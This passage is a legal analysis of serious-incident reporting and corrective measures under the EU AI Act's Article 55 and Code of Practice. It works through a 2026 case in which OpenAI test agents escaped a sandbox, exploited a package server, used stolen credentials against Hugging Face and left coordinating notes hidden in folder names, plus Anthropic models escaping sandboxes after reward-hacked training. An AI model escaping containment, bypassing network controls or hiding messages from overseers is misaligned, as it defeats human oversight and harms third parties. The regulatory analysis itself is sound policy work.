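The reporting deadlines may never start to run for a company that does not look for its model's involvement in serious incidents, because Measure 9.3 applies when signatories "become aware" and does not mention what they should have known. A signatory that ignored obvious warning signs would be breaking its promise in Measure 9.1 to look for incidents, but could still claim to have met every deadline in Measure 9.3. The AI Office could answer that deliberately avoiding knowledge is incompatible with the purposive reading that signatories have accepted, though this would be easier to argue if the Code stated it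 explicitly.

A signatory must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, but the Code does not define that likelihood as a percentage. The phrase seems to require more than a theoretical possibility, so an accusation with no details would probably not be enough. However, the signatory cannot wait for its investigation to finish before reporting.

The Code uses one test for suspicion and another for starting the clock, so the time limit could run out before a provider suspects anything. For example, a provider might learn on 1 March that a man who took his own life had used its chatbot, but have no reason to connect the two until 20 March, when his family sends it the conversations. If "involvement" means only that he used the chatbot, the ten-day limit would have ended on 11 March. It makes more sense to read "involvement" as involvement in causing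 the death, so that the clock starts on 20 March. But a provider that relied on this reading would have to explain why it had not looked at the conversations earlier, if it had access to them.

The Code also doesn't specify whose knowledge starts the clock. If any employee's knowledge is enough, the clock may start when an engineer who doesn't know about Commitment 9 learns of the incident. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company gains time by passing information upwards slowly. A reasonable compromise is to start the clock when the information reaches the staff who handle incidents, as long as the company has a working process for getting it to them. The choice makes little difference for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's staff made the connection within about a day of starting to investigate. It would matter much more in a company where one team had the evidence for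 weeks before passing it on.

The AI Office may struggle to check whether a report is on time. Measure 9.2 requires the start and end dates of the incident, but not the date on which the signatory became aware of its model's involvement. The European Commission's form for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised that it was reportable. Signatories would do well to include the date they became aware of their model's involvement, even though Measure 9.2 doesn't require it. Otherwise, the AI Office has to ask them for it or work out from the chain of events when the reporting period began.

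### Exceptions to the deadlines

The deadlines for initial reports apply "save in exceptional circumstances". The Code does not define these circumstances, either here or in the transparency chapter, which uses almost the same phrase for late answers to downstream companies. A cyberattack that has disabled the signatory's own systems would probably qualify, and a police request to keep an investigation secret for a few days might too. An unfinished internal investigation should not qualify, because investigations are normally unfinished two or five days after a company discovers an incident, and the Code already allows for gaps in the first report.

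The exception affects only the timing of the initial report, which the provider must still send. Measure 9.3 contains no such exception for intermediate or final reports.

Commitment 9 has no clause that lets small companies report less, although a recital of the Code mentions that they "may be exempted from some reporting commitments" and Commitment 7 expressly lets them give less detail in the reports they write about a model before release. Few small companies are likely to train a model with systemic risk in any case.

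### What each report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items as a minimum. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the last two may follow later.

| Item | Initial report | May follow later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or best approximations | Yes | |
| 2. The harm, and the victim or affected group | Yes | |
| 3. The chain of events that led to the incident | Yes | |
| 4. The model involved | Yes | |
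| 5. A description of the available material on the model's involvement | Yes | |
| 6. What the signatory has done or intends to do in response | Yes | |
| 7. What it recommends that the authorities do | Yes | |
| 8. A root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs and any failed or circumvented safeguards | | Yes |
| 9. Connected patterns from post-market monitoring, such as data on near misses | | Yes |

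This is a lot for a company to report within two days, but the Code makes it manageable in three ways. Signatories provide the information "to the best of their knowledge", match the level of detail to the severity of the incident, and state in the report which items they do not yet have. A first report could therefore state that the victim is a hospital, and that the signatory does not yet know how the attackers got in and is still searching its logs. It could not simply omit the question of how they got in.

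The chain of events (item 3) covers roughly what happened, and the root cause analysis (item 8) covers why. For the Hugging Face attack, the chain of events would include the agents' escape from the sandbox and their use of stolen passwords. The root cause analysis would have to explain why the models behaved this way and quote or describe their inputs and outputs. This analysis can take weeks, especially if investigators have to read the reasoning of several hundred agents.

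Even item 4, which looks like the easiest, may need correcting later. OpenAI's public description of the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack changed between July and August. If an initial report in July used the first description, OpenAI would have had to correct or clarify it in the next report. The three stages exist partly to allow such corrections, since a company that had to get everything right the first time would report much later.

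Under item 5, the signatory describes the evidence but does not have to send the logs with the first report. The AI Office can see from the description what evidence exists and therefore what it could later request.

In item 7, the company under scrutiny advises the authorities, which is unusual. This advice is most useful when the danger extends beyond one company. For example, a provider whose agents had found an unknown flaw in widely used software could recommend that the AI Office warn others. A provider can also state that it has no recommendation.

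Item 9 covers only patterns from post-market monitoring. If a signatory had seen its agents get past a barrier in earlier internal tests, as OpenAI had in May, those observations would not clearly fall under item 9. They would still belong in the report, because they are part of the chain of events or help to explain the cause.

A signatory may redact a report only as far as other EU law requires. Data protection law might require it to remove a victim's name, for example. Commercial sensitivity alone does not seem to be a ground for redaction. The Code instead protects trade secrets by treating reports as confidential under Article 78 of the Act once the AI Office has them.

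### Intermediate and final reports

While an incident is unresolved, the signatory updates its initial report at least every four weeks and adds whatever it has learned about the remaining items. If it has learned nothing new, it must still send an update, though a short one should be enough.

Samwald and colleagues consider an incident resolved once the signatory has "adopted corrective measures" to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The Hugging Face incident therefore remained unresolved after the attack ended, until OpenAI had taken such measures.

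The signatory is the first to judge whether an incident is resolved, and it has some reason to do so early, because resolution ends the four-weekly reports. But resolution also starts the 60-day limit for the final report, which must cover all nine items, including the root cause. A signatory that declares an incident resolved without understanding its cause will have to say so in that report. The AI Office could also reject the claim of resolution, on the ground that a signatory can hardly have mitigated a risk it does not understand.

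The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so a signatory could keep filing updates for years without breaching Measure 9.3.

If a signatory resolves an incident before the initial report is due, it does not have to submit an intermediate report. The Code does not state whether one document can then serve as both the initial and final report, but there is no obvious reason why it could not if it covers all nine items and is submitted by the earlier deadline.

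### Reporting similar incidents together

If several similar serious incidents occur "within the reporting timelines", a signatory may include them in the reports on the first one. It must still meet the first incident's deadlines, which later incidents do not extend.

The rule works well for a run of new incidents, such as twenty companies suffering the same kind of attack in one week, but less well for old ones. In July 2026, Anthropic found three incidents together in its old records, but they had not occurred within any reporting period because none had started. On a literal reading, Anthropic would have to report each one separately, though the AI Office would probably prefer a single report that compares them.

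If the fourth incident, which Anthropic's first search missed, was reportable, its own five-day period started when Anthropic became aware of it. Anthropic could reasonably have described it in an update on the first three, but only if that update arrived within those five days.

The Code does not define "similar". Incidents with the same model, cause and type of harm should qualify. Combining a data theft and a suicide in one report merely because both involved the same model would be hard to justify.

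### The Commission's reporting template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, three months after the duty began to apply. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), and its fields match the information required under Commitment 9. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission issued it in PDF and Word formats and expected it to make reporting more consistent and transparent.

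The law firm act legal lists the same nine points of information to report as Measure 9.2, from the dates of the incident to patterns connected with it. A provider can therefore prepare most of a report from the Code alone. The firm also repeats the rule that a provider may report similar incidents together if it meets the deadlines for the earliest one.

act legal remarks that, with reports in three stages, "one would expect" a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The remark implies that the template lacks one. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, from September 2025, does have such a field, with options that include a combined initial and final report. If the template for models has no equivalent, providers should label the stage themselves. An AI Office official who receives a report with no root cause analysis needs to know whether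 more is coming.

The Act does not require providers to use the template, and a provider could report the same information in a letter. Providers that have not signed the Code can also use the template. It is probably the easiest way for them to show that their reports contain the "relevant information" the Act requires.

According to act legal, the Commission also makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the Code's recital states. The firm compares this to the EU's data protection rules, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to a sanction, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more confident in the principle. He argues that providers have an incentive to treat doubtful cases as below the reporting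 threshold because filing looks like an admission, and that the recital removes that implication.

The statement probably helps most in these doubtful cases. A company can report an event without accepting that the law required it to or that it did anything wrong.

### When national authorities must be told too

Every report goes to the AI Office. It is unclear whether a copy must also go to a national competent authority, a body that a Member State has appointed to apply the AI Act. The Act requires this "as appropriate" and the Code "as applicable". Recital 115, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers*, refers without qualification to reports to "the Commission and national competent authorities".

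The article makes national reports conditional, so the recital cannot oblige providers to notify authorities in all 27 Member States of every incident. Two situations seem to meet the condition.

In the first case, another rule already requires a national report. If the model's provider also makes a high-risk AI system involved in the incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. This will rarely come up before December 2027, when the Act's main requirements start to apply to the first group of high-risk systems.

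The second is when a national authority needs to act. Suppose a small local company's chatbot, available in one country, has contributed to a death there. The AI Office supervises the model, but the national authority may be the one that can deal with the chatbot. Item 7 supports this reading, since under it the signatory recommends what national authorities should do "as applicable", and an authority can't use a recommendation it never receives. In the Hugging Face case, where the victim was a US platform and the attack came from an internal test, it is hard to identify a national authority that OpenAI should obviously have told.

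A provider unsure whether a national authority needs the report could send it to the AI Office on time and ask the office. This seems a sensible way to handle the vague provision in Article 55, but it would not excuse a missed deadline under Article 73.

Reports under the AI Act do not replace those required by other laws. If attackers steal personal data from a company, it generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Companies covered by the NIS2 Directive must give the national cybersecurity authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A provider whose own systems are breached may therefore have to notify two other regulators before its five-day deadline under the Code. Victims may also go to the police. The Record reports that Hugging Face did so before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

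### A timetable for the Hugging Face attack

The timetable below applies the reporting stages to the Hugging Face attack. It assumes that OpenAI had a duty to report, although MLex reported a dispute over the testing exemption, and that the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach. It also assumes that OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July 2026 and filed each report on the last permitted day.

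| Step | Latest date | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | 25 July 2026 | 5 days after 20 July |
| First intermediate report | 22 August 2026 | 4 weeks after the initial report |
| Further intermediate reports, if still unresolved | 19 September, 17 October and 14 November 2026 | Every 4 weeks |
| Final report, if OpenAI resolved the incident on 26 August | 25 October 2026 | 60 days after resolution |
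| Final report, if OpenAI resolved it on 30 November | 29 January 2027 | 60 days after resolution |

The two resolution dates are only illustrations. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, but publishing an explanation does not resolve an incident under the Code. If OpenAI had adopted the necessary measures by then, it would have owed only one intermediate report. The later date shows how long the process can take if the measures are adopted more slowly.

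25 July was a Saturday. A 1971 EU regulation on time limits moves a deadline that falls on a weekend to the next working day, which would be Monday 27 July. But that regulation governs EU legislation, and it is doubtful whether it applies to a voluntary code. A cautious signatory would file by the Saturday.

If the attack had caused only serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, OpenAI would have had fifteen days to report it instead of five, until 4 August. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, began on 2 August, after the five-day limit had ended but before the fifteen-day limit would have.

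A report filed on time could still have reached the AI Office two weeks after the attack began on 11 July. Most of that delay was the time OpenAI took to discover its agents' role, so a shorter deadline would have made little difference.

The filing date is not public. OpenAI had contacted the Commission by 21 July, at least four days before the five-day limit expired on 25 July. But officials said only that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them "bilaterally", according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. If that first contact covered the seven items, OpenAI met the deadline. A short phone call would not count as an initial report under the Code, in which case the formal report may have come before or after 25 July. Euractiv confirms that OpenAI reported the attack but gives no date.

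Anthropic had a tighter margin. It had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, so a five-day limit would have ended on 29 July, a day before its public announcement. The officials said Anthropic contacted them before the announcement, which is consistent with a report that was on time or a few hours late.

It is unclear which deadline would apply to DseWiki, the wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a noticeboard. TNW points out that a model that behaves in unintended ways without causing concrete harm "has no obvious reporting clock". Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before the company spoke publicly. If the agents' conduct was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI should therefore have reported it well before it confirmed the incident on 5 September. Outsiders cannot check whether it did because, according to EFE, the Commission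 has declined to say when it received OpenAI's report.

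## What must be reported about corrective measures

A provider's report must cover "possible corrective measures" as well as the incident itself. Article 55 does not define the phrase. The Code's definition of a resolved incident suggests that a corrective measure can either help the victim, for example by replacing stolen passwords, or make a repeat less likely.

### Whether the provider must carry out the measures

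A provider can comply with Article 55(1)(c) by describing measures it has not yet taken. Providers of high-risk AI systems face a stricter rule. After reporting a serious incident, they must investigate "without delay", assess the risk and take corrective action (European Commission, *Article 73*). The legislators did not put these words in Article 55, so a court is unlikely to interpret "report" as a duty to act.

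Article 73 also forbids providers to alter a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, unless they first inform the authorities. Article 55 has no such rule for models. This gap matters because a company may want to retrain a misbehaving model quickly, and if it doesn't keep the old version, nobody can test that version again. When OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on 5 July 2026, it preserved the server's storage, although Article 55(1)(c) did not expressly require this.

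The duty to act comes mainly from point (b) of the same paragraph, which requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). If an incident reveals such a risk, the provider must reduce it, regardless of what it writes in its report. Point (d) also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a provider must fix its security if an intruder steals its model weights.

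These duties do not cover every serious incident. If a chatbot contributes to one person's death through a rare fault that the provider believes will not recur, the provider must report the death and any possible corrective measures, but it could argue that no systemic risk at Union level remains to mitigate. Article 55 also does not require a provider to repair the damage to a victim such as Hugging Face. A victim would have to rely on other law for that.

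Signatories of the Code have promised more under Measure 1.2, which commits them to take information about serious incidents into account throughout the model's lifecycle and to implement mitigations, "including addressing serious incidents as appropriate". Commitment 9 covers only tracking, documenting and reporting, although act legal lists addressing incidents through corrective actions among its obligations. A company that sends the AI Office a perfect report and then does nothing would therefore break Commitment 1 but not Commitment 9.

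Under Measure 4.2, the Code's strongest rule on corrective measures, signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon will not be, signatories must take appropriate measures before proceeding. They must restrict, withdraw or recall the model if necessary, add safeguards, and then assess the risks again. Because the rule covers development, it can require a signatory to stop training an unreleased model.

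Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them in its Safety and Security Framework, but the Code requires a safety margin that allows for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". After agents escape from a sandbox, a company can hardly keep the same margin without explaining why it is still large enough.

The Commission can also request mitigation itself after evaluating a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.

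### The response, the recommendations and the root cause

Three of the nine items in Measure 9.2, which the Commission's template follows, deal with corrective measures.

Item 6 covers what the signatory "intends to do or has done" in response, "if anything", so a signatory may answer that it has done nothing. Because the item covers both plans and completed steps, the difference between them matters. "We are strengthening our monitoring" could mean that a new system has been running for a week or that someone has proposed one. A useful entry would give each measure a date and a status, and state which weakness it addresses.

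The timing of the signatory's recommendations to the authorities (item 7) can matter. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of its package server Artifactory, about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had found in it. A recommendation that the AI Office warn other users would have been useful once JFrog had a fix ready, but an earlier warning might have helped attackers.

Item 8 is the root cause analysis. Signatories promise to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents so they can use the findings in their risk assessments. Because this analysis may follow after the initial report, a company may have to describe its response before it knows what went wrong. Its first entries will mostly concern stopping the incident, and it should revise them once it understands the cause.

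OpenAI's first repair shows why the order matters. On 5 and 6 July, after finding that agents had taken control of Artifactory, OpenAI removed a login credential shared by many tests, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and restricted the requests agents could send it. But by 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board, writing their notes in folder names instead of in files. On 9 July, an agent got past the outbound network controls by exploiting other parts of Artifactory.

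The repair fixed the flaws that staff had found, but not the agents' tendency to look for others. OpenAI's report traces this behaviour to 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time looking for a way round the problem and tried to attack Artifactory. The agents that built the second message board were running on a model trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. Shutting down a server does not undo what a model has learned, so an analysis that covered only the software flaws would have recommended at best half of the repair needed.

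### Updating the Framework and the Model Report

After a serious incident, a signatory may also have to revise its Framework and its Safety and Security Model Report, which explains why the company considers a particular model's risks acceptable. The time limits below come from the Code as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| When a review is due | When there are reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined | When there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined |
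| Time to complete it | Update "without undue delay" after the assessment | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds |
| Access for the AI Office | Within five business days of confirming the update | Within five business days of confirming the update, with a possible extension of up to 15 business days |
| Routine review without an incident | Assessment every 12 months | Update every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions |

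The five-day limits start only when the company has confirmed the update by giving the approvals its own procedures require. If it confirms a new Model Report on Monday 5 October 2026, the AI Office must have access by Monday 12 October. If approval takes another two months, access is delayed by the same time, and to object, the AI Office would have to argue that the company had not finished within a reasonable time. The extension is meant to help a company bring a model to market. It applies only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly provides an interim report.

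In a Framework assessment, the company checks whether its processes are adequate for the coming year and whether it has followed them since the last assessment. It must record any failures to follow them, with reasons, and make a remediation plan if there is a risk of further failures. The AI Office could learn more about OpenAI's missed warnings from this assessment than from the incident report, because the assessment covers both whether staff departed from procedure and whether the procedure itself was poor.

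Updating a Model Report is more work, because the signatory must first repeat the full process of identifying, analysing and deciding on the model's systemic risks. The Code's examples of sufficient grounds for an update include a serious incident or near miss involving the model "or a similar model". OpenAI therefore had good reason to update its report on GPT-5.6 Sol after the model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Other companies with similar models had to consider whether their own reports were still right.

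The unreleased research model probably had no Model Report to update, because signatories must provide one only when they place a model on the market. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Similarity under the Code depends on capabilities, tendencies and access to tools, so comparable scale alone does not make the two models similar. But it makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the research model's conduct reveals nothing about GPT-5.6 Sol.

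### The published repairs

The incident reports of OpenAI and Anthropic are confidential, so the measures discussed here come from the companies' public statements and press coverage. The companies may have told the AI Office more, or described the same measures differently.

A good entry under item 6 would separate containment (stopping the immediate danger), repair (fixing the damage or the flaw behind it), and prevention (making similar incidents less likely).

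| Measure | Purpose | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped its hacking tests and asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials | Containment | Partly. Hugging Face knows about the credentials |
| OpenAI paused deployment-focused training for two weeks | Containment | Not without its training records |
| OpenAI closed the flaws it had found in Artifactory | Repair | Only by attacking the server in a controlled test |
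| OpenAI extended automated monitoring of its agents | Prevention | Partly, by running the monitors on records of the attack |
| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations | Containment | Yes, by asking the outside testers |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | Containment | Not without its training records |
| Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes | Repair | Only with access to the sandboxes |
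| Anthropic set rules for outside testers | Prevention | Yes, at least that the rules exist |
| Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Not a response to these incidents | Not from public information |

### OpenAI's measures

OpenAI announced the two-week training pause in August 2026. Axios reported that by the end of the month, OpenAI was still pausing some work on its models and delaying the release of its next one, Astra. Unlike a delayed release, a training pause is visible to almost no one outside the company, and it repairs nothing by itself. An adequate entry would state which training runs stopped, on which dates, what OpenAI changed in the meantime and what conditions had to be met before training resumed.

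OpenAI's technical report sets out a longer-term plan with four parts, which are security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. The security part includes tighter limits on network access across OpenAI's research systems and regular automated attacks on its own defences. The monitoring part extends the automated checks on agents' reasoning. These measures match the causes better than the July repair did, because they do not depend on staff already knowing which flaw an agent will use.

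OpenAI also tested whether the safeguards in its products would have helped. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records of the attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are useful evidence about the products but weaker evidence that OpenAI can test models safely, because a test of a model's full hacking ability has to run without some of these safeguards.

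Besides METR and Redwood Research, the security company CrowdStrike took part in OpenAI's review, helping to validate the findings and identify improvements (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. OpenAI could reasonably have cited the outside reviews in its root cause analysis, but they would not show that the new controls work, because they were not independent tests of the finished repairs.

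### Anthropic's measures

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is closer to what an entry under item 6 should look like, because it states what has resumed and what has not. The company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August. It also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the same date, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

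The main corrective measure is a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly has internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests for escapes. It found no escapes from its own sandbox tooling, but found several misconfigurations that models had used, and was still fixing them. An incident report should include unfinished fixes like these, even though they make the response look less complete.

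Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved. It also asks that prompts forbid internet access rather than state that the model has none, because the models in the July disclosures had been falsely told they were offline. In one case, the fictional target also had the same name as a real website.

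Sealing the sandbox would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In such tests, live monitoring and the instructions on what the model may do matter more than how well the sandbox is sealed.

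Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed to its incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the view that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but it does not establish what caused the real incidents. Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause.

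Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers would not belong under item 6 as a response to the July disclosures, because the effort began in early April and most teams had finished by early summer, before the company knew about any of the incidents. The same applies to its month-long freeze on changes to training environments in April, during which it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. Both could still appear in the root cause analysis as safeguards that were in place but did not prevent the incidents. Anthropic concedes that the security effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

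In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair criticism of the old systems, since Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. The new classifier is meant to address it, but the public has only Anthropic's own account of how well the classifier works. Anthropic has also added tests before release, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It admits that its earlier checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

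### Accuracy about proposed measures

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier has said that the Act requires incident notifications to be accurate and faithful about the measures a company proposes. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color published the remark in Spanish. Regnier was answering questions about the German wiki, so his remark should not be read as a criticism of OpenAI's report on Hugging Face.

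Those words are a sensible reading of Article 55, although they do not appear in it. Inaccurate information about a corrective measure is worse than none, because it could persuade the AI Office to stop asking questions.

Accuracy is harder to judge for a plan than for a completed measure. The Code accepts that information about future developments is "subject to change", so a company that abandons a planned repair has not necessarily misled anyone. If it has found a better solution, it can say so in its next report. Even if it has dropped the repair without a replacement, it must correct what it told the AI Office, because leaving the old plan in the report would make the entry inaccurate, however sincere the plan was at the time.

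### Whether a fix has to work

Neither Article 55(1)(c) nor Commitment 9 expressly requires a provider to prove that a corrective measure worked. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the signatory has "adopted" measures. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that the law require developers to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up to ensure they carry out the changes. It also criticises the EU rules for not requiring independent investigations or routine sharing of lessons across the industry.

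The periodic reports partly answer the criticism. If a corrective measure fails while an incident is unresolved, the failure should appear in the next four-weekly update. The AI Office can use the root cause analysis in the final report to check whether the measure addresses the cause. The Code also requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust" against attack, and its recitals recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether they work. The AI Office could therefore refuse to treat an incident as resolved if the measure did not work.

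But the reports can also fail to show that a repair has failed. Suppose OpenAI had treated the takeover of Artifactory as a serious cybersecurity breach when it found the damage on 5 July. It could have declared the incident resolved on 6 July, after closing the flaws, and filed an initial report by 10 July with a convincing list of repairs. By then, agents had been back on the internet for two days. OpenAI would not have had to file an intermediate report, and its final report would not have been due until 4 September. The AI Office would probably have learned of the failed repair from the separate report on Hugging Face, after the damage was done.

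It would help if the Code also required the final report to state how the signatory tested each repair, what the test found and whether anyone outside the company took part. OpenAI, for example, could have let agents attack the repaired server under close supervision before resuming normal testing on 7 July. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do much the same by having the model try to break out of the sandbox before the evaluation begins. No test can prove that an agent will never escape again, and companies would rightly object to a rule that demanded such proof.

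## What the Commission can do with a report

Article 55 does not specify what the AI Office must do after receiving a report. Under Article 73, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report about a high-risk AI system, but the AI Office has no such deadline for reports about general-purpose AI models. It can keep the report on file, ask questions about it, or start a case that could end in a fine.

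### Who may see the report

Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the Act, to keep confidential any information they obtain in doing so. Article 78(1) protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. It makes an exception for cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as a person revealing misconduct in the public interest. Recital 167 adds national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings to the interests that officials must protect.

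Authorities must also keep the information secure and delete it once they no longer need it, according to SpringLex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. Security matters because a good root cause analysis may show exactly how an agent broke into a server. The AI Office could cause problems if it deleted reports too early, since a report from 2026 may help it recognise a pattern in 2029.

Under the last paragraphs of Article 78, authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The AI Office could therefore warn other users of a flawed program without publishing the provider's report.

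Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*, so it also protects reports from the year before enforcement began. It may not have justified the Commission's refusal in September 2026 to say when OpenAI's report had arrived, because a filing date is unlikely to be a trade secret, though the Commission could argue that it was protecting an inquiry. The Commission could probably publish the number and dates of reports each year without breaching Article 78.

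### Informal contact

The AI Office spent the first year of the duty receiving information from providers and holding what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act also allows a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests information, access to a model or corrective measures, but the AI Office can send a formal request without one.

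Informal contact is quick and suits a first report that still has gaps, but the provider can decline or delay. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* reports that officials confirmed on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them about their incidents. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". The Commission gained the power to do so on 2 August.

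### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. These documents include the provider's own record of a serious incident, so the Commission can compare that record with the report. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work.

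A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

The power to request information is probably the Commission's most useful power after an incident. The outside reviewers OpenAI invited to study the Hugging Face attack looked at a period that excluded late May, when staff first saw agents reaching the internet. The Commission could ask for the May logs, the names of the teams that saw them and the messages those teams sent. OpenAI might reply that the Act does not cover tests of unreleased models, so the information is not needed to assess compliance. That reply would be weak because a released model was involved, and because the Commission needs the facts to decide whether the Act applies.

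### The Commission's own evaluation

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board. It can do so if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. Documents that a company hands over voluntarily do not count as information gathered under Article 91, so the Commission has to send a formal request first. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, and this does not require an earlier request.

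*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows evaluators' access to include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access may match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, evaluators could rebuild the test in a secure environment and see whether the model tries to escape again.

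The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work. It must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared ownership, staff or resources. This safeguard is sensible, but it may count against some of the best-qualified candidates, because organisations that know how to test advanced models have often worked with the companies that make them.

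An evaluation examines the model, but many of the important facts about an incident concern people. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would not show why OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June. Articles 91 to 93 do not empower the AI Office to interview people or inspect premises when it investigates a model provider, so it has to put its questions in writing or raise them in a dialogue. According to Mondaq, it does have those powers for certain AI systems under its direct supervision.

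The Office also has few people for this work. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that only 40 of the Office's staff worked on AI safety. The Office has hired more since, but a full evaluation of one advanced model could occupy much of a team that size.

### Measures, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with certain obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the text published by the Commission, the power to request compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. This may be a drafting error, but it makes it unclear whether the Commission can use this power to make a provider set up a working process for tracking incidents.

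The Commission can request mitigation of systemic risks only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict or withdraw a model without meeting that condition, though any measure must be necessary and appropriate.

A recall would be hard to justify as a response to a late report. Even after the Hugging Face attack, withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol from customers would not have made OpenAI's internal tests safer. A recall would make more sense if an incident revealed a dangerous fault in the product itself, such as a chatbot giving many users the same lethal advice.

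A provider can avoid a formal request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding. For example, OpenAI could commit to having outsiders attack its sandboxes before each round of hacking tests. If the Commission closed a case because of that commitment and OpenAI broke it, the Commission could reopen the case.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, based on preliminary evidence of an infringement. Providers may well challenge this power in court, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention it and the Commission created it in a regulation about procedure.

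### What the Commission can fine

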